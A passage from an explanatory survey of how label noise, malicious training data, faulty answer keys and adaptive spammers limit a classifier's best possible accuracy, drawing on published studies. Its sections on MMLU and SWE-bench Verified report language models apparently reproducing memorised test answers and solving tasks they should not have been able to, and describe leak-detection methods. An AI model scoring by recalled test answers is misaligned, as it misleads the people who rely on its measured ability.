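In the example, α is zero and γ is 29%, because 20 of every 70 messages recorded as wanted are unreported spam. Measuring on the noisy labels instead of the true ones lowers the best possible AUC from 0.921 to 0.801 and raises the lowest possible balanced error from 15.9% to 25.6%. But the detector that is best on the noisy labels by either measure is also best on the true labels by the same measure.

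Developers who set a threshold by its false positive rate get no such protection. Suppose the provider wants to flag at most 1% of wanted mail. With correct labels, the best filter would catch 37% of spam at that limit. With the noisy labels, the mail recorded as wanted includes a lot of high-scoring hidden spam, so the provider has to raise the threshold until at most 1% of that mail is flagged. The filter then catches only 3.5% of spam, and its real false positive rate is below 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Yao and colleagues that ignoring label noise leads to such excessive caution.

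Correcting for one-sided noise requires the noise rates, and Zhang and colleagues show that noisy data alone generally don't determine them. Suppose that even the most spam-like messages have a spam label only 60% of the time. Users may fail to report 40% of spam, or 40% of those messages may be wanted, and the records fit both explanations. Zhang and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities is a weighted sum of known features, as it is for the two bell curves. Under that assumption, the noisy data determine both the noise rates and the true class probabilities. In simulations and on real data, the method performed almost as well as one with perfect knowledge, but its guarantees require that the assumption hold and that the noise vary only by class.

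### An opponent who inserts examples

Under malicious noise, each training example has probability η of coming from an opponent, who may choose both the input and the label. Valiant introduced this model in 1985, and Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied how much of this noise any learner can tolerate. They wanted a worst-case model because computer faults may garble data in unpredictable ways. They proved that if η is ε/(1 + ε) or higher, no learner can guarantee an error below ε.

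Diochnos gives a version of the proof that needs only two possible inputs, u and v. Input u makes up 1 − ε of all cases and v makes up the remaining ε. Two rules are possible. Both put u in class 1, but the first puts v in class 1 and the second puts it in class 0. Whenever the opponent gets to insert an example, it is v with the wrong label. The learner therefore sees

- u with its correct label, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε);
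- v with its correct label, with probability (1 − η)ε;
- v with the wrong label, with probability η.

The last two are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). The learner then sees v equally often with each label, whichever rule is true. Any label it chooses for v will be wrong under one of the two rules, where its error will be ε. If the noise rate is higher, the opponent can use the surplus to insert honest examples.

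Solving for ε gives a floor of η/(1 − η), or about 5.3% at 5% malicious noise. Suppose that v makes up one case in 19 and that the learner has 10,000 training examples. The opponent supplies 500 of them, all showing v with the wrong label. Of the 9,500 honest examples, one in 19, or 500, shows v with the correct label. A million examples would still produce a tie, with 50,000 of each label. Under random flips at the same rate, only 5% of the labels on v would be wrong, and the learner could identify the correct label from a small sample.

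The proof assumes that the learner always gives the same answer to the same input. A learner that tosses a coin each time it receives v is wrong on v half the time under either rule, so its error is ε/2. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no randomised learner can guarantee an error below half the old floor, but with a reasonable amount of data they achieved only six sevenths of the old floor. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, April 2026) gave an algorithm that approaches half the old floor with only a moderate number of examples. At 5% malicious noise, the floor for randomised classifiers is therefore 2.6%.

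Blanc also worked out the error floors for stronger opponents, who see the whole dataset before deciding what to change. The table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee at a noise rate of 5%.

| What the opponent can do | Same answer every time | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replace examples picked by chance | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Replace any 5% of the examples | 10% | 7.5% |
| Flip any 5% of the labels | 10% | 5% |

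The 7.5% in the second row also falls to 5% if the learner knows how common each input is, for instance from a trustworthy collection of unlabelled examples. More labelled data can't lower that 7.5% floor.

All these floors are worst cases. They require some input, or group of inputs the learner can't tell apart, to be common enough to matter but rare enough for the opponent to outweigh. Blanc shows that if no single input is common, a deterministic classifier can do about as well as a randomised one. A particular spam filter may therefore do better than the floor, but its developer can't guarantee this without knowing more about the mail or the opponent.

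### Finding the best rule in a reasonable time

The results on random flips show which rule is best but not how to find it, and there can be too many rules to check them all. Diochnos repeats Angluin and Laird's proof that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training labels is NP-hard, even for simple rules of the form "if all of these features are present, answer yes". No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case. A different method can still learn these simple rules from noisy examples by estimating which features are harmful and dropping them.

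The problem is harder under Massart noise, where the chance of a flipped label varies by example but never exceeds a fixed limit η below one half. This is more realistic than a uniform rate because people make more mistakes on hard cases. A perfect rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels, because the correct label is the more likely one for every input. But among imperfect rules, a less accurate one can disagree with the labels less often than a more accurate one. Suppose one filter errs on 10% of messages, all with reliable labels, and another errs on 15%, all with labels that are wrong 40% of the time. The first filter's errors add 10 percentage points to its disagreement with the labels, while the second filter's errors add only 3, because the wrong labels often match them.

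Researchers have studied Massart noise most closely for halfspaces, which are rules that multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Many early spam filters had this form. Suppose a halfspace classifies every message correctly, but 10% of messages have a 40% chance of a wrong label and the rest are always labeled correctly. The perfect rule disagrees with only 4% of the labels. The known fast algorithms that work for any distribution of inputs guarantee only a rule that disagrees with at most slightly more than 40% of them, as if every label were as unreliable as the worst ones. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) describes strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, can guarantee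 anything better.

Recent work has reduced the data needed to reach this level but has not lowered the level. Diakonikolas and Zarifis consider halfspaces with a margin, meaning that no example lies within a distance γ of the boundary. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best earlier method needed 1/(γ⁴ε³) examples to get within ε of the limit η, while theirs needs 1/(γ²ε²). If both γ and ε are 0.1, their method needs a thousandth as many examples. Its data requirement also matches the best known guarantees for random flips, and *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) also concludes that Massart noise is no harder than random noise in this setting. Diochnos's survey from November 2026 still gives η as the error that fast algorithms can approach.

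This barrier can disappear if the inputs follow a known distribution. When every feature follows an independent bell curve, fast algorithms can get close to the lowest possible error for halfspaces that split the cases evenly. For other halfspaces, the known method's running time grows like the number of features raised to the power log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed excess error. Cutting ε from 10% to 1% doubles that power. These methods didn't check whether the data fit the assumption. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that works for both kinds of halfspace. If the data pass, the algorithm certifies that its rule is nearly as accurate as the best halfspace. The running time is similar to that of the earlier method.

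For rare targets, uniform noise can be harder to handle than noise concentrated on the difficult cases. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages are spam and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. About 108 messages will be labelled spam, and 99 of those will be ordinary mail of every kind. If the mistakes were concentrated near the boundary between the two classes, the mislabelled messages would resemble spam and so help to show what spam looks like. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) proves a result of this kind for normally distributed inputs. Averaging the examples with the rarer label gives a good estimate of the boundary's direction when the noise fades with distance from the boundary, even if labels right beside it are almost random. The paper suggests training first on labels from careful annotators,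 whose mistakes are mostly on ambiguous cases, and then on the uniformly noisy labels.

A learning method can also fail on noisy data that a different method would handle well. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, adding or adjusting one rule at a time to reduce a total penalty for mistakes. In the popular versions, the penalty is a convex function, which makes it easy to minimise but very high for a confident mistake. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proved that for any such penalty and any rate of random label flips above zero, there is a dataset of four examples on which the method gets half wrong.

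All four examples belong to the positive class, and each has two features. One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The rule "positive if the first feature is above zero" classifies all four correctly. But it assigns high confidence to the example at (1, 0), so the penalty is large whenever noise flips that example's label. The method can reduce the penalty by giving more weight to the second feature. The example at (γ, 5γ) leads it to shift the weights further that way, until it classifies both examples at (γ, −γ) as negative. More data doesn't prevent this, and neither do the standard precautions of stopping the training early and limiting the size of the weights.

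Long and Servedio pointed out that another kind of boosting, which combines the simple rules in a branching program instead of a weighted vote, learns all four examples correctly despite the noise. The 50% error is therefore a plateau of one method, not an accuracy ceiling. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the problem is the restriction to weighted votes, not the convex penalty or the boosting algorithm. This fits Long and Servedio's own explanation. A weighted vote must make either many errors with small penalties or a few with large ones, while a more flexible model could have equally low confidence everywhere, so that all its errors have small penalties.

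### What neural networks do with wrong labels

Neural networks are flexible enough to avoid that problem, but they can memorise the wrong labels. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) by training standard networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. The networks learned to reproduce every training label, but their accuracy on new photographs was no better than guessing. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their error on new photographs rose with the share of random labels.

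The nearest-neighbour rule shows how memorising noisy labels reduces accuracy. Suppose that the classes don't overlap, that 20% of the training labels are flipped at random, and that there is enough data for each new case to have many near-identical neighbours. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest neighbour will be wrong 20% of the time. A classifier that uses the same data but takes a majority vote among the nearest 11 will be wrong only 1.2% of the time, because it errs only when six or more of those labels are wrong.

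Neural networks can also average out a great deal of noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly. On average, 10 of the 100 random labels are right by chance, so the correct digit gets 11 labels out of 101 and each wrong digit gets 10. That small lead is enough if there is plenty of data, and Rolnick and colleagues found that the networks needed larger training sets as the proportion of random labels rose. Far fewer wrong labels would remove the lead if they all favoured the same digit, for example if most sevens were labelled as ones.

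People's labeling mistakes are not purely random, because people confuse particular classes and have trouble with particular pictures. Wei and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2022) by having three paid workers relabel each CIFAR-10 training image. Majority votes were wrong for about 9% of the images. A "worst" set of labels, which used a wrong label wherever at least one worker had given one, was wrong for about 40%. A network trained in the ordinary way was about 93% accurate with the original labels, 88% with the majority votes and 78% with the worst labels. DivideMix, a method that treats suspicious labels as missing and uses two networks to fill them in, reached about 93% even with the worst labels. A better training method could therefore recover most of the accuracy lost to these human errors.

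Another approach is to discard suspicious examples before training. The cutstats method compares each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours and keeps the examples that agree best. *Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data* (Shubham, Karjol and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this works. Suppose two classes are equally common, 20% of the labels in each are wrong, and a vote among neighbours gives the right class 90% of the time. Keeping only the examples whose label matches the vote leaves 74% of the data, and by the paper's formula only 2.7% of the remaining labels are wrong.

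Whether the cleaner set is worth the lost examples depends on the quality of the neighbours. The bound that Shubham and colleagues use for the extra error caused by noise is proportional to

1 ÷ ((1 − α − γ) × √(number of examples)),

where α and γ are again the shares of wrong labels in the two recorded classes. In the example, filtering lowers the bound by about a quarter. If the neighbours' vote were right only 60% of the time, filtering would leave 56% of the data with 14% of the labels wrong, and the bound would rise by about an eighth. The developer would do better to keep everything.

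In photographs and other inputs with thousands of numbers, an example's neighbours are often a poor guide to its label. Shubham and colleagues propose comparing examples after removing differences that don't affect the class, such as rotation. If the developer doesn't know which differences those are, a network can learn some of them from unlabelled data. Shubham and colleagues report that comparisons learned this way can substantially improve the selection of examples to keep. But an unusual example with a correct label may also disagree with its neighbours, so a strict filter can remove the examples that would teach a classifier the exceptions.

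## How much of a measured plateau comes from wrong answers in the test set?

Flaws in the test account for half or more of the mistakes that strong models appear to make on many well-known tests, but almost none on others. This share grows as models improve, so a faulty answer key that hardly mattered when a test was new can later cause most of the plateau.

### The arithmetic of a faulty key

Suppose that a test has two classes, that a share η of its labels are wrong, and that a classifier's true accuracy is a. If the classifier's mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes, the earlier formula for random flips in training labels also applies to the test. In terms of accuracy, it becomes

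measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η.

The second term counts the cases where the classifier and the label are both wrong, and therefore match, since there are only two classes. With 6% wrong labels, a perfect classifier scores 94% and one that is 98% accurate scores about 92.2%. In a test with 1,000 classes, two wrong answers rarely match, so the second term is nearly zero and the score is close to a(1 − η).

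The classifier with 98% true accuracy appears to be wrong on 7.8% of cases. In three quarters of those cases, the classifier is right and the label is wrong. For a classifier with 80% true accuracy, wrong labels in the same test set would cause only a fifth of the apparent errors.

A classifier can score above 94% on this test if its mistakes are correlated with the labellers'. For example, a classifier that is right about every correctly labelled case and repeats half of the wrong labels scores 94% + 3% = 97%. This is higher than a perfect classifier's score of 94%, even though its true accuracy is 97%. If it repeated all the wrong labels, it would score 100% with a true accuracy of 94%.

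Classifiers can learn such mistakes when the same people, or the same procedure, labelled both the training data and the test set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes an ImageNet photograph of a snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper. The paper traces the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake is a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell apart from a horned viper. If the training photographs contained the same error, a network would learn to call sidewinders horned vipers, and that answer would be marked correct on the test.

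### Finding suspects in ten test sets

For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model to pick out suspect labels. For each item, a model that had not trained on its label gave a probability for every class. From these probabilities they estimated how often labellers confused each pair of classes, and therefore how many labels were wrong in total. They then flagged that many items, starting with those where the given label's probability was furthest below that of another class.

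Five paid workers looked at each example with a suspect label and chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. For the two largest collections, the workers checked only a sample. On average, they confirmed that 51% of the suspect labels they checked were wrong. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10% for QuickDraw's sketches, with an average of 3.3%. The rate was about 6% for ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as its test set.

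These rates are lower limits because the workers saw only examples the model had flagged. Experts who examined a sample of the unflagged ImageNet photographs found problems with 16% of them, which would bring the total close to 20%. More than half of these extra problems were photographs that showed a second class as well as the labelled one, so the total depends heavily on what counts as an error.

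When Northcutt and colleagues removed the errors from the ImageNet test set, the ranking of 34 models hardly changed. But the ranking almost reversed on the photographs that had a clear correction. NASNet, a large network, came first when scored against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. This suggests that the larger network had learned more of the labellers' mistakes. The comparison may favour ResNet-18, though, because the researchers used ResNet-50, a closely related network, to select which photographs to check and to suggest the corrections.

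Mislabeled photographs with a clear correct label made up only 2.9% of the test set, too few to affect the overall ranking of networks. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if such photographs made up 9%. They could not tell whether large networks reproduce the labeling mistakes because they learn them from the training labels or because developers repeatedly tune their designs on the validation set.

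### What ImageNet models still get wrong

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs. Their trained annotators drew boxes around the objects that stood out and could consult several models' predictions. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

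In an earlier relabelling, called ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), 15.7% of the labels are wrong by that standard. The two relabellings agree on only 86% of the photographs about whether the original label is right, so the accuracy ceiling that wrong labels impose on ImageNet is uncertain by several percentage points.

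Volkov and colleagues published scores that can be used to check for learned mistakes. Of the 48,114 photographs that contain at least one valid object, 4,150 had a wrong original label, so a model that named only objects really present could score at most 91.4% against the original labels. EVA-02, a strong network trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 91.3%, just below that limit. But it also scored only 91.4% against the new labels, so it was still wrong about more than 4,000 photographs.

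EVA-02 came so close to the limit by giving some photographs the same wrong label as the original test set. Its scores imply that it did this for at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabelled photographs, or about a third. With 1,000 classes to choose from, independent mistakes would almost never match this often. In some of these cases EVA-02 and the old label may both be right, since the new annotators were not wildlife experts.

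GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, gained much more from the new labels, with its accuracy rising from 72.5% to 77.6%. It relies less on ImageNet's training labels, so it had less opportunity to learn their quirks. Part of its gain also comes from a more lenient scoring rule, which gives a model credit for naming any of the labelled objects in a photograph.

Guo examined the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label and 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 recognised. Guo also cites a 2022 study by Vasudevan and colleagues, who found that about half of the best models' remaining ImageNet answers marked wrong were not mistakes.

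### Exams for language models

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers have long used to compare language models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions in each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of all the questions had errors, including 57% of those in virology. One virology answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. When only the virology questions without errors were counted, the model Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 57% to 93%, and it moved from 16th place to a tie for first.

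In law and formal logic, some models scored as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones, or better. A model that answers correctly should lose marks where the answer key is wrong, so Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the exam. Another possible explanation is that some of the flawed questions were merely unclear, and a model could still guess the intended answer.

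Developers often stop using a test once scores reach 90 or 95% and attribute the remaining errors to wrong answers in the key. To check this, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen such tests and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. They gave each question to several models, inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong, then corrected wrong keys and removed contradictory or ambiguous questions. In one arithmetic problem, which began with 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, the key gave the answer as 2.

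On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, the average model made 18.8 errors before the cleaning and 4.3 after it, so faults in the test accounted for 77% of the errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so faults in the test accounted for about half, compared with only 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions. Models still made real mistakes on most of the cleaned tests. For example, most models of January 2025 failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it" gets full of ink, because they took "it" to be the pen.

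Answer keys can also go out of date. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports using language models to check several English question sets before translating them into Korean. The models found errors in 13.4% of the answers in Web Questions, many of which change with time or have several acceptable forms. In a set of reasoning puzzles, they found only one error in 1,000.

Unusual patterns in models' answers can also reveal bad questions. If a test measures a single ability, strong models should do better than weak ones on every question, so a question on which weak models do better is suspicious. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, applied statistics of this kind to nine tests, and experts confirmed problems in up to 84% of the flagged questions. This method would probably miss a wrong answer that all the models have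 learned, and the method Vendrow and colleagues used would certainly miss it.

### Why the hardest tests have the most errors

Test makers often create a harder test by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. This also keeps many questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. If π is the share of wrong labels in the original pool, c the share of those wrong labels that survive the filter, and f the share of all items that survive, then

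share of wrong labels in the new test = π × c ÷ f.

In Guo's experiment with 66 classifiers, 11.1% of the photographs were mislabelled (π) and 3.8% of all the photographs survived (f). About 21% of the mislabelled photographs survived, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rose to 61% among the survivors.

ImageNet-Hard is a published test built with a filter like this. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those, none of the accepted answers is correct. When Guo added the correct classes to the accepted answers, the best model's score on that half rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. But when Guo also removed the wrong labels and left out images with no valid class, the score rose by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes, where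 it had named something not in the picture.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, kept only questions that leading models failed. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, put the error rate at 18% after its own check. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Others had more than one defensible answer.

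*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all of Humanity's Last Exam with experts and language models. They confirmed 668 questions, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions, first for all of them and then for those where the repair changed the question or the answer.

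| Model | All, original | All, after repair | Changed, original | Changed, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, which suggests that about a quarter of the text questions had a flaw that affected scores. The repaired answer keys may slightly favor models because language models helped check them, although experts made the final decisions. Even after the repairs, every model got more than half of the questions wrong, so the flaws explain only a small part of the gap between the models' scores and 100%.

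The five models kept the same order, as the formula for independent mistakes predicts. According to systems-analysis.ru, in June 2026 the research group Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the rankings again stayed broadly similar.

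### Scores that are too good

A model that has already seen the answers may also score above the limit set by a faulty answer key. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks graded by hidden software tests instead of an answer key. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. For example, some hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

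If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that appeared in the software's release notes but that the task did not explicitly ask for. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this test.

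OpenAI needed a long audit to learn which tasks a model should not have been able to solve. In a July 2025 talk, *Data-Centric Machine Learning via Bayes-accuracy Estimation*, Ishida proposed building a known ceiling into a test from the start. A question might ask for 3 times 6 and then tell the model to pick 1, 5, 10 or 15 at random and add it to the result. The test maker also picks one at random and publishes only the sum, say 23. A model that multiplies perfectly will match the published answer a quarter of the time, or half the time if there are only two numbers to choose from. A model that scores well above this ceiling has probably trained on the published answers.

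A binomial test shows how far above the ceiling a score must be to be suspicious, by calculating how often luck alone would produce it. On 1,000 questions with a ceiling of 50%, even a perfect model that had never seen the answers would score at least 55% less than once in 1,000 tries. The true answers also can't be worked out from the published ones, since a published answer of 23 could come from a true answer of 22, 18, 13 or 8.

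A lower ceiling tends to reveal leaked answers after less training on them, but it also brings models' scores closer together. Two models that can solve 80% and 90% of the questions will score 5 points apart with a ceiling of 50% and only 2.5 points apart with a ceiling of 25%. Leaks are also harder to detect in weak models. A model that can solve 60% of the questions should score about 30% under a 50% ceiling, so leaked answers could add almost 20 points without being detected.

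In experiments, the method detected several kinds of leak. It often detected leaks even when the model had trained on a translation of the test, especially into a similar language, though it failed on translated GSM8K problems with written reasoning. It also detected leakage from an automated search that repeatedly adjusted a model based on its scores on a hidden test until the model scored above 50%.

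Only the makers of new tests can use this method. For existing tests, researchers have to estimate the ceiling, and a score above an estimate is much weaker evidence of a leak because the estimate may be wrong.

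## What does an opponent who adapts do to the best possible accuracy?

An opponent who adapts can lower the accuracy ceiling, not just the accuracy of one classifier. If disguise is easy enough, the ceiling falls to that of a coin toss. It falls less when disguise is hard or defeats the opponent's own purpose.

The Bayes error is defined for a mix of inputs in each class that stays the same whatever the classifier does. That assumption is reasonable for photographs of cats, which don't change because a program has learned to recognise them. Spammers, however, can change their messages after finding out which ones get through. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, distinguish this from ordinary drift. Methods for tracking drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

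### Moving one of the curves

In the earlier task with one bell-shaped feature, where wanted mail has a mean of −1 and spam a mean of +1, the best threshold is 0 and the error is 15.9%. Suppose spammers rewrite their messages to lower the feature by one unit in each, which moves the spam mean to 0. With the old threshold, the filter misses half the spam and still blocks 15.9% of wanted mail, for an average error of 32.9%. Retraining on the new mail moves the threshold to −0.5, halfway between the two means, and lowers the error to 30.9%, the minimum given earlier for these curves.

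Retraining therefore removes only 2 of the 17 percentage points of error that the spammers added, the 2 that came from using an old threshold on new mail. The other 15 came from the greater overlap between the curves, which no rule based on this feature can undo. If the spammers move their messages by two units, the curves coincide and no such rule can do better than chance.

More evidence helps after a one-unit move. If the filter could classify 100 independent messages from the same sender together, the average of the feature would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. The best threshold would then be five standard deviations from each mean, and the filter would misclassify fewer than one in a million senders. After a two-unit move, 100 messages would be no more useful than one message.

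Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, generalized this cutoff to the security margin, the average change per observation at which two sources become indistinguishable, however many observations the detector has. They proved that the margin equals the earth mover distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth. For two bell curves of equal width, with change measured by its square, the margin is the squared gap between the means. Here that is 4, the square of the two-unit move. The proof assumes independent observations and a detector that uses only how often each value occurs.

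Deliberate changes lower the best possible accuracy more than the same amount of random noise. Suppose one source produces ones 70% of the time and another produces them 50% of the time. An opponent who can change 20% of the second source's symbols can turn zeros into ones until it also produces 70% ones, and the two sources then look identical. Flipping a random 20% of the symbols would leave the second source at 50%, because as many ones would become zeros as zeros would become ones.

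### When disguise pays

How far spammers move their messages depends on what it costs them. Suppose a message is worth v to the spammer if it arrives and nothing if the filter blocks it, and that the cheapest effective disguise costs c. The spammer gains v − c by disguising the message and nothing by leaving it alone, so disguise pays only if c is less than v. If the disguise works with probability p and getting caught costs an additional L, perhaps because the spammer loses an account, the condition becomes

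c < p × v − (1 − p) × L.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) suggests accounting for the risk of detection by subtracting the expected loss from the expected gain. If a spammer gains 10 cents when a message succeeds, loses 20 cents when it is caught, and has an 80% chance of success, the spammer should spend at most 4 cents on disguising it.

In the bell-curve task, suppose that disguise always works and that lowering the feature by one unit costs the spammer k. The spammer will then move a message by at most v ÷ k units. If the threshold is t, all spam below t + v ÷ k gets through, and the spammer gives up on the rest. The table shows the error with the threshold left at 0 and with the best threshold for each level of disguise.

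| Affordable move (v ÷ k) | Error with threshold at 0 | Best threshold | Error with best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 0 | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 23.4% | −0.25 | 22.7% |
| 1 | 32.9% | −0.5 | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 42.5% | −0.75 | 40.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | −1 | 50.0% |

The errors are the same as if the whole curve had moved, although the spammers now change only the messages that need it. If they can move each message by up to one unit and the filter uses the best threshold, 7% of spam passes unaltered, 24% passes after being altered, and the spammers give up on the other 69%. A more complicated rule can't have a lower error than the best threshold, because the spammers could respond to any rule by moving every message the full distance, and the rule's error would then be at least the Bayes error for the moved curve.

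Countermeasures can lower v, what the spammer earns from a delivered message, or raise k, the cost of disguise. Doubling k reduces the farthest move the spammer can afford from 1 unit to 0.5, which lowers the error floor from 30.9% to 22.7%. Halving v has the same effect.

A feature stops helping a classifier once opponents know about it and can change it at no loss to themselves. In the earlier example, a second independent feature lowered the error floor from 15.9% to 7.9%. If spammers can set that feature to anything they like, they can copy its distribution in wanted mail, and the floor returns to 15.9%.

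Other changes defeat the opponent's purpose. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) used this distinction to decide how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a spam review on Apontador, a Brazilian site that recommends places. It treated the number of words as easy to change, because a spammer can write longer or shorter messages at will. It treated removing a web address or phone number as a greater loss, because the message then brings in less business. A spammer could also post on the pages of lower-rated places, but fewer people would read the message there.

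When a spammer gets a message past the filter by removing the link to a fraudulent shop, the filter's accuracy falls, but the message can no longer do much harm. The error rate therefore makes this kind of disguise look more damaging than it is.

### The opponent's best reply

Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains or loses utility with each kind of right or wrong decision, and may lose some by measuring a feature. The adversary gains utility from each malicious case that passes and loses some for each feature changed. Dalvi and colleagues solved one round of the game for naive Bayes, a common type of spam filter that adds up a score for each word. The adversary's best reply is to find the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the smallest loss of utility, and to make them only if that loss is less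 than the gain.

Suppose an email's score is 6 points over the blocking threshold. Delivery is worth 20 to the sender, and each word added as disguise subtracts 1 from that value. If the most innocent words available lower the score by 1.5 points each, four are enough, and the sender still gains 16. An email more than 30 points over the threshold isn't worth disguising, because 20 added words would use up its whole value and lower the score by at most 30 points.

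They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, but it missed all 481 after the simulated spammer added up to 20 words to each. A filter designed to anticipate the additions missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164.

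The second filter did so well because a spammer who always makes the easiest change is predictable. For each innocent-looking message, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that message, and blocks it if the total is high enough.

The same thing can happen in the bell-curve task. Suppose the threshold is 0 and spammers can move messages by up to one unit, but move them only as far as necessary. Messages that started between 0 and 1 then end up just below 0. A developer who retrains on this mail can catch all of them by lowering the threshold very slightly, and will measure an error of 15.9%, far below the 30.9% floor in the table. Once the spammers discover the new threshold, they move their messages slightly further, and the error goes back to 32.9%.

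Dalvi and colleagues found a similar cycle when they let the game continue for several rounds. The filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. The words the spammer added became common in spam, so they no longer indicated legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, and they became indicators of legitimate email again.

### Committing to a rule first

A developer can choose the rule that will do best after opponents have adapted to it, rather than reacting to their last disguise. A game in which one side commits and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game in economics. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applies this model to spam filtering, with the filter's developer moving first. The best thresholds in the table solve a small game of this kind.

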